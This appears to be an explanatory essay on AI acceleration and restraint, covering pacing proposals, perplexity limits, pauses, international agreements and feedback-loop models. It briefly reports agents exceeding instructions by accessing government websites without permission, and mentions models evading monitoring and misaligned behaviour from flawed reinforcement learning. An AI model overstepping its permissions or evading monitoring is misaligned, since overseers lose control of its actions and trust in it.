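In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that AI companies must slow down so that work on preventing harm can keep up, though he still opposes a complete pause. In his November essay, he proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. This would directly lengthen the delay in the research loop. Anthropic will start with an experimental 14-day period.

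The forecaster Eli Lifland (2026) calculates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that one such limit, a 60- to 90-day wait applied to every model improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the developer keeps to the rule throughout the acceleration.

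Postponing a single training run appears to achieve much less. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. Research continues in the meantime, so the later run can start from better methods.

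In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and says Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when he ought to stop the car. Häggström assumes that extremely capable AI is six more generations of Claude away, in which case the waits would total 84 days. That is enough time to find some faults in each model, but probably not to solve a difficult research problem.

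#### Pauses and voluntary promises

OpenAI briefly went further in late September 2026, when it paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes its promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," which left the decision to OpenAI.

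Altman had told staff earlier that month that OpenAI might coordinate a pause with its rivals, though agreement could be difficult, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Companies that agree to hold back products also risk breaking antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from jointly restricting supply.

On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala) notes that it creates no legally binding rules. Audits could help the companies trust one another's promises, but the accord mainly concerns risk management, and the companies could comply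 with it without slowing AI development.

### A shared limit on capability

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that rival developers adopt common limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that people must restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to themselves. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each limit. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman also warn that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if people could not understand it.

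Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." A limit that rises with developers' confidence would restrain them very little if only they judged that confidence. It could still restrain them if outsiders had to approve the safeguards.

#### Perplexity as a measure

A common limit needs a measure that every developer can use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model that typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a lower perplexity is better. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 2.3 for a perplexity of 10.

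Under the limits Kaplan (2026) describes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each laboratory would promise not to pass a given loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses going back to GPT-3.5, although this showed competitors where the company stood. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more than keeping this from competitors.

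A limit on perplexity has one clear advantage over a limit on training compute, because it would also count pretraining gains that came from better algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency keeps rising, so developers under a compute limit could keep building more capable models without using more compute.

#### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He also raised three objections, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports with figures.

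He first objects that loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, yet scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

The measure is also easy to game, because a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Finally, a limit that covered only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of reinforcement learning exercises contributed to recent incidents.

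Kaplan also wants laboratories to track the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. This would close the most obvious loophole, but using more measures leaves more room to dispute whether a developer has reached the limit.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much a perplexity limit could slow AI progress. He compared models with openly available weights and found that those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time. They improved 52% as fast as the best open models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same held for frontier developers, a fixed limit would cut a year's progress to about six months' worth. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to them, and companies under a limit would probably put much more effort into reinforcement learning, so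 the true slowdown could be smaller.

Developers would also have to trust one another's numbers. An outside evaluator could test the pretrained model on text that the developer had never seen, but would need access to the model. Kaplan and Pachocki have exchanged information and identified a real technical problem, but their companies have not agreed on a number, a date or a penalty.

### Yoshua Bengio's advice to leave

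In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged people who put safety first to quit the leading laboratories.

Researchers are scarce, so a company that loses many of them must slow down or pay more to replace them. Those who stay make its safety promises more credible, even if they have little say in its decisions. Resignations can also attract political attention, as Jacob Coxon's did.

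But if employees leave, the same companies could keep racing with fewer people inside to object. OpenAI dropped its October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns, and a company without such people might have released it. Amodei says recruits also spread good practices when they tell other companies why they chose Anthropic. A few quiet exits would mostly change who writes the safety reports, so leaving probably works best when many people do it together and say what would bring them back.

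### What governments have agreed

The US and China have started talking about AI, but no published agreement limits its development. When Trump hosted Xi Jinping in September 2026, the two countries agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not show either side how fast the other's research is moving.

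They met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said, without giving details, that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements. Even if both sides meant it, a rule about military decisions would not restrict how they train their models.

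Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The two most important governments, the US and China, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

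On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). His appeal is not binding. The UN includes nearly every country, so it could give an agreement broad legitimacy, but a framework that the US or China rejected would not affect most frontier development.

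The November essay in the Communist Party journal Qiushi may be more informative about whether a deal is possible, because it also warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. If Chinese leaders share that view, they may already be in an assurance game. But an essay is easy to publish, and a government that wanted its rival to slow down might publish the same warning without slowing down itself.

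### How earlier agreements worked

#### The ozone treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. The treaty first required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and later amendments required a complete phase-out.

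The treaty restricted members' trade in CFCs with non-members, so a country that refused to join could lose suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer countries agreed to set up a fund to help them pay for the change. China and India joined soon afterwards. In terms of the payoff tables, these measures reduced a country's gain from racing and increased its gain from cooperating.

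Scientists can also measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned gas and later traced much of it to eastern China. The emissions then fell. No instrument can detect a secret AI training run in this way. CFCs had substitutes that worked nearly as well, so companies could keep selling refrigerators, but a developer that gives up a more capable model has no equivalent product to sell.

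AI is easier to control in one respect: only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and very few make the most advanced chips. Countries that joined an agreement could restrict chip sales to those that refused, much as the ozone treaty restricted trade with non-members. But the US already limits chip exports to China, so it would have to offer something in return for Chinese cooperation.

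#### Asilomar

In July 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared creating dangerous microbes by accident. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume under safety measures matched to the risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded.

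The biologists slowed down before anyone was hurt, which is what many people want AI developers to do. They replaced a broad pause with more precise restrictions in only seven months, and regulators loosened the rules within a few years as the experiments proved safer than feared. But most of these researchers depended on public grants, so a funding agency had real power over them. A pause of a few months mainly put academic papers at risk. The biologists also had little money at stake, whereas frontier AI developers owe hundreds of billions of dollars for computing they have already ordered.

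### Objections to slowing down

Slower progress delays benefits as well as risks. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a six-month delay would mean about three million more deaths.

Three million deaths would be a serious loss, but they amount to about 0.04% of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be expected to prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.04 percentage points. The case for slowing down depends on using the time to make AI safer, since a pause that left the danger unchanged would delay the cures for no benefit. Governments can also exempt useful medical systems from limits on frontier models.

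*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* warns that a government could abuse its power by slowing every developer except one it favours. The Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic during a dispute with the company, so the danger is not just theoretical. Published criteria and independent appeals would reduce it, but they could also delay the response to an emergency.

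Politicians most often object that anyone who refuses to join a slowdown gains an advantage. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites an estimate from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so this gap roughly indicates the American lead. A two-month slowdown by US developers alone would roughly halve that lead, unless Chinese developers also slowed because they had fewer American advances to copy.

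American companies could therefore slow down briefly without China, but not for years. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the US should pause AI research soon to show China it is serious, then negotiate. If China still insisted on racing, he would have the US resume development as slowly as it could without losing its lead. The US would lose little under this plan if China agreed quickly. A long negotiation would be much more dangerous for the side that had paused, so even a government that wanted a deal would probably set a date for starting again.

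## Comparing the strength and speed of the loops

Governments may need years to negotiate a slowdown, while an AI developer can start using a better research tool the day it is ready. The research loop is therefore faster than the loop that runs through government agreements, but it isn't necessarily stronger. A treaty that halved the pace of AI development for ten years would have a far larger effect than a tool that raised it by 1%.

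### Why the loops have no single ratio of strength

The loops are measured in different units, so their measurements can't be compared directly. Economists measure research automation by how much extra research effort each improvement in AI brings, and they measure investment in dollars. Pollsters count voters who are worried about AI, and historians count the months between an accident and the law passed in response.

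Comparing the loops requires working out how much each one changed the same quantity over the same period. Suppose investment and research automation would have raised the best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index by 11 points this year, but new rules reduced that gain by 1 point. The reinforcing loops were then 11 times as strong as the balancing ones. If the reinforcing loops would add another 11 points next year, but restrictions on data centres increase the loss to 5 points, the ratio falls to 2.2. A ratio that is correct for one year can therefore be a poor guide to the next.

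Schoenberg, Davidsen and Eberlein (2019), in *Understanding model behavior using loops that matter*, turn this idea into a method for analysing simulations. They first score each link in a loop. For a link from x to z, the size of the score is:

*change in z caused by x ÷ total change in z*

The score of a link from x to z is positive if an increase in x pushes z up and negative if it pushes z down. A loop's score is the product of its link scores. A loop, or a set of loops, is dominant if it explains at least half of the change across the model in a chosen period.

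The method can only compare loops that are connected within one model, and nobody has a tested model that connects AI research, investment, accidents and elections. A loop also scores zero whenever one of its variables is not changing. A regulator's power to halt training would therefore score zero until the regulator used it, even if it then proved strong.

The Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, rates the accelerating loops as two to three times stronger than the slowing ones in one version and three to four times stronger in another. No published measurement appears to support either range, and nobody has measured the gain of most of the loops.

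### The six loops side by side

In the table, a gain above 1 would let a loop sustain acceleration by itself.

| Loop | Gain | Delay | Trigger | What it acts on | What weakens it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Not measured | Weeks through investors' expectations, years through new factories | Higher revenue, or hopes of it | Chips, data and staff | Shortages of capital, chips and power | Good on spending, poor on how spending responds to capability |
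| Research automation | Roughly 0.6, perhaps 0.3 to 1.1 | Seconds for some tools, months for a new model | Any improvement that helps research | Algorithms and training data | Harder ideas, too few chips for experiments | The most detailed, but uncertain and partly redacted |
| Complacency | Not measured | Not measured | A period without a serious accident | Safeguards, so risk more than speed | A serious accident | Experiments on single links, mostly outside AI |
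| Regulation after accidents | Not measured | Days under existing powers, 8 months to many years for new laws | Visible harm with a clear cause | Usually the product involved | Fading attention | Good case histories elsewhere, few AI cases |
| Public concern | Not measured | Months for a local vote, up to two years for a federal election | Visible effects on people's lives | Data centre sites and particular products | Habituation, and builders who move elsewhere | Good polls, little on how much development slows |
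| Agreement among rivals | Not measured for AI | 28 months from the ozone hole report to a treaty, not measured for AI | Shared fear and a way to check compliance | Training, release or research use of models | A rival that refuses or cheats | Few historical cases, no binding AI agreement |

Research automation is the only loop with a numerical estimate of its gain, a rough calculation using September 2026 figures. The other five could be strong or weak. Economists have studied the research loop most closely because its parts are easier to put into equations, so having an estimate doesn't show that this loop is the strongest.

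The evidence on the loops' timing is better than the evidence on their strength. Investment and research automation respond to almost every improvement in AI, while accidents, elections and treaties come at irregular intervals. However, an official who already has the power to stop something can act within days, much less time than a training run takes.

A restraint on one input can also leave another unaffected. Suppose training compute and algorithms contribute equally to AI progress, and restrictions stop all growth in compute. The pace of progress would halve, but it would return to its old level if AI then doubled the speed of algorithmic progress. In practice, a lack of new chips would probably slow work on algorithms too.

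### Models that combine several loops

Cunningham and colleagues use a formula that combines research and investment but leaves out politics, which they discuss separately as a barrier that could stop an acceleration. They argue that if progress still depends on more compute, even minor obstacles to releasing models would slow revenue growth and therefore chip purchases.

Political restraint could in principle be a negative term in such a formula. If the research and investment terms added up to 1.1, a restraint term of −0.2 would lower the total to 0.9, too little for self-sustaining acceleration. But the total doesn't reflect when each loop acts. If the restraint took two years to take effect, the acceleration would continue until then.

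Burtsev simulates rival blocs of countries that put 20% more effort into research but learn from one another only after a year's delay. The blocs reach AGI in 9.0 years, sooner than the more open laboratories in his other scenarios, but then take longer to reach superintelligence. Competition can therefore speed up progress without making each improvement lead to further improvements any faster. The inputs are illustrative, and the simulation has no voters or regulators.

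Game theorists have modelled how developers and regulators adapt to each other. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews this work and criticises it for neglecting the social setting, including users' expectations, which can change what developers build and disclose. It adds that a race is not inevitable, because laboratories could share safety tests or agree to share extraordinary profits.

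A system dynamics model of pausing AI, also from 2026, covers more of the political process. In the model, AI development harms people now and creates risks for later. Both make the public angrier, which leads to regulation that limits development. Activists strengthen this response, and industry lobbying weakens it. The modellers put nearly every quantity on a scale from 0 to 1 and reconsidered their assumptions when the results looked implausible to them.

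The output therefore isn't evidence of which loops will prove stronger, and the modellers value the exercise mainly for exposing their own assumptions. They have not yet varied those assumptions systematically to see which results still hold. They also model accidents as a smooth rate, although legislators often respond to one dramatic event and ignore many smaller ones.

They also built a much simpler model with a more general lesson. It can be written in two lines, where the gap is AI capacity minus the restraint on it:

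*monthly growth in capacity = a × gap*

*monthly growth in restraint = b × gap*

If *b* is smaller than *a*, the gap widens and capacity grows exponentially. If the two are equal, capacity grows by the same amount each month. If *b* is larger, restraint catches up and capacity levels off. For example, if capacity starts at 100 with no restraint and *a* is 10%, capacity levels off at 300 when *b* is 15% and at 1,100 when *b* is 11%. A restraint that grows only slightly faster than the growth it opposes will therefore stop that growth eventually, but very late. This version also assumes that people respond at once, and any delay would let capacity grow further before the restraint took effect.

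### How much AI improves before a restraint acts

Dividing a restraint's delay by the doubling time gives the number of doublings that happen before the restraint acts. If a quantity doubles every 6 months and the restraint takes 24 months to act, the quantity doubles four times and grows 16-fold. If it doubles every 3 months, it doubles eight times and grows 256-fold. So when the pace of growth doubles, the delay must halve, here to 12 months, to keep the growth at 16-fold.

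The result depends on which quantity is doubling. The training compute of notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year, or 16- to 25-fold over two years. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, the combined growth over two years is 144- to 225-fold. The example's two doubling times could therefore describe the same period of AI progress, one measuring compute alone and the other including better algorithms.

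Neither figure measures how much more dangerous AI becomes. At the rate Cunningham and colleagues use, 16 times the training compute adds about 18 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. The danger could rise very little over those 18 points, or it could jump when a model first becomes able to break into well-protected computers.

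The length of tasks that AI can complete is closer to what people care about. METR measures this length by how long the same tasks take a person. In the original data that METR (2026) describes, the length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which would be 11-fold growth in two years. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would be 64-fold growth in two years. The figures for long tasks are less certain because, as of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

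All these calculations assume a steady doubling time. If instead the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before, the quantity doubles seven times in 24 months, growing 128-fold.

Growth during a regulatory delay is hardly a problem when the delay is short. If regulators respond in three days, as they did after the second 737 MAX crash, a quantity that doubles every six months grows by about 1% before they act. Over the eight months that the 1938 drug law took, it would grow to about 2.5 times its starting size.

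### The argument that restraint will come too late

The pessimistic argument has four premises:

1. AI progress keeps accelerating.
2. Nobody restrains AI until it has done visible harm.
3. Institutions cannot respond much faster than they do now.
4. A late restraint cannot repair the damage.

If all four are true, each new danger arrives sooner than the last while responses take as long as ever, so eventually one does permanent harm before anyone stops it.

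#### Whether progress keeps accelerating

The best evidence for acceleration is METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. But that estimate mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues also tested models' judgement. Newsroom America reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

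Benchmarks may exaggerate what AI can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark with figures from inside two companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. If the factor stayed constant, institutions would have 20 more months before a given ability reached real work, but AI would still improve just as much during any later delay. Slower growth would help institutions more. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts implied. Slower growth over a few months at one company casts doubt on the fastest forecasts, but it doesn't establish a slower trend.

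Forecasters also disagree. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey from August 2025 that asked whether effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Experts put the probability at 20% and skilled general forecasters put it at 8%. Jack Clark of Anthropic was more confident in May 2026, when he gave 60% odds that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts concern different events, and the survey predates most of the evidence of acceleration.

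An economic slowdown could also interrupt the acceleration, but nobody can rely on one coming at the right time. Growth would be worrying even without acceleration, since steady doubling every six months produces a 16-fold increase in two years.

#### Whether restraint needs an accident

Governments sometimes act on AI before any harm is visible. The US government restricted Anthropic's Mythos because of what the model might do, and lawmakers passed most frontier AI laws in anticipation of harm. Cunningham and colleagues see the reaction to Mythos as a reason to take political barriers more seriously, because the administration had previously favoured a hands-off approach.

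A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Foresight has so far led to only light or temporary restraint in the US, so strong and lasting restraint may come only after an accident, or at least a frightening near miss.

#### Whether institutions can respond faster

A legislature can't speed up its work as much as AI development speeds up. Software can draft a bill in minutes, but opponents still need time to read it, and elections happen on fixed dates. Ord expects self-improving AI to speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, so AI capabilities would advance faster relative to safety research, careful discussion inside companies and society's ability to understand what is happening.

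Using existing authority, such as the EU's power to withdraw a model from its market, avoids much of this delay. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* accepts that a rapid acceleration would outpace normal policymaking, so it recommends that governments prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence appears. It also suggests emergency plans for several kinds of extreme progress, and safe ways for officials to use AI in their work.

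Governments that control chip exports or electricity connections can also slow the growth of AI computing power. They can do this without understanding the latest model, but it doesn't affect chips that are already running.

These physical limits might matter most during a sudden acceleration. In one of Burtsev's simulations, superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI. If software were ready for that step within six months, computing capacity would have grown only 1.8-fold by then, even at the recent rate of 3.3-fold a year. Developers would therefore need to start with about 55 times as much capacity as AGI required. The factor of 100 is an assumption, though, and better algorithms could reduce it.

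#### Whether a late restraint can repair the damage

Some damage can be repaired. A company can replace stolen passwords, and programmers can fix a flaw that an AI system has exploited. But nobody can reliably recall a model once people around the world have copied it, and passing a law after a deadly epidemic can't undo the deaths.

The balance between attack and defence varies by field. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that AI could speed up both sides in computer security. In biology, AI might help people design viruses and vaccines equally fast, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make, distribute and administer each dose of vaccine.

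Late restraint also gets riskier if AI improves in larger jumps. Ord points out that society can learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems cause, but only if people use them for a while before much stronger ones arrive. If a developer goes from a modest model to an extremely capable one in a single release, the first serious accident may involve the extremely capable one.

The argument is convincing for new laws that legislators start writing after a disaster, at least where the damage is permanent, but much less so for powers that officials already hold and are willing to use. Restraint could therefore succeed, but it may depend on decisions that governments make before they know whether they will need them.

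### When restraint is too strong

A restraint can also do more harm than it prevents, as the near halt to US reactor construction after Three Mile Island may have done. A serious AI accident might similarly lead a government to ban useful medical AI along with dangerous systems.

A strong response is especially risky when it is also slow. A legislature that sees no effect from its first rules may add stricter ones, just as the car dealer with slow deliveries ordered too many cars. By the time all the rules take effect, developers may already have solved the original problem.

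A crude pause can also make the first models released after it a much larger advance than usual. If a government stops large training runs for a year but factories keep making chips at the recent rate, the world will have 3.3 times as much AI computing capacity when training resumes as when the pause began. A pause on training therefore works better if it also covers the growth of computing capacity, or if developers resume gradually.

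Powers that let a government act faster would also make it easier for that government to favour one developer. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* therefore recommends that policymakers weigh the danger of abuse and the harm from delayed progress against the danger of unchecked acceleration.

Governments can alternate between weak and excessive restraint. If a government does little for years and then faces a disaster, it will probably write rules in a hurry, with poor information and a frightened public. Modest limits that loosen when developers show that they have good safeguards would reduce the risk of both mistakes.

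### What different remedies change

Suppose it takes 6 months to notice a problem, 15 to pass a law and 3 to enforce it, for a total of 24. The table shows how much a quantity that doubles every six months would grow before the response is complete if better reporting removed the delay in noticing the problem, existing authority removed the need for a new law, or both.

| Preparation | Time to respond | Growth before the response |
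|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 16-fold |
| Reporting | 18 months | 8-fold |
| Authority to act | 9 months | 2.8-fold |
| Both | 3 months | 1.4-fold |

Reporting shortens the delay but does not stop anything by itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* proposes that developers report standard figures to governments and outside auditors. These would include how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms improve, and how they divide spending between people, experiments and AI systems that do research. Current reporting laws either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify such figures.

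The same paper suggests that independent evaluators test AI systems before developers use them internally, or that supervisors work inside the companies, as government inspectors do at US nuclear plants. Supervisors would mainly provide information earlier. Tests before internal use would also slow the research loop directly, as would the waiting period Amodei proposes.

Limits agreed in advance take effect when a measurement triggers them, so no accident has to happen first. Ord mentions speed limits on how much capability may increase each month and compulsory pauses at certain levels. A speed limit would also cap growth during any later response. If a rule prevented capability from doubling more often than every six months, capability could grow at most 16-fold during a 24-month response, however fast research could otherwise go.

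It may be hard to tell when a developer has reached such a limit. METR could say only that it was "plausible" that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. A legal limit would require a clearer finding, or a rule that stops work whenever the finding is unclear.

In Burtsev's simplest model, the number of chips does not affect the reproduction number, so limits on compute may slow AI progress without changing whether research amplifies itself. The time gained could still be valuable. In practice, compute limits could also weaken the amplification if they left many of AI's ideas untested or lengthened the wait for each new system. Nobody has measured how large these effects would be.

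*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also suggests that data centre operators could prepare ways to pause particular research work. This would turn a slow restraint into a fast one, if someone had the legal power to order the pause. Such a pause would do less economic damage than shutting down a whole data centre, because ordinary customers could keep using it.

Other remedies don't aim to slow AI down, and would help even if nobody managed to. Developers could run automated research on networks with no outside connection, so that a misbehaving system would do less damage before anyone noticed. Governments could support safety research and medical defences with computing time, prizes or guaranteed purchases. Some of these measures take years to put in place, so governments would have to start before an acceleration was obvious.
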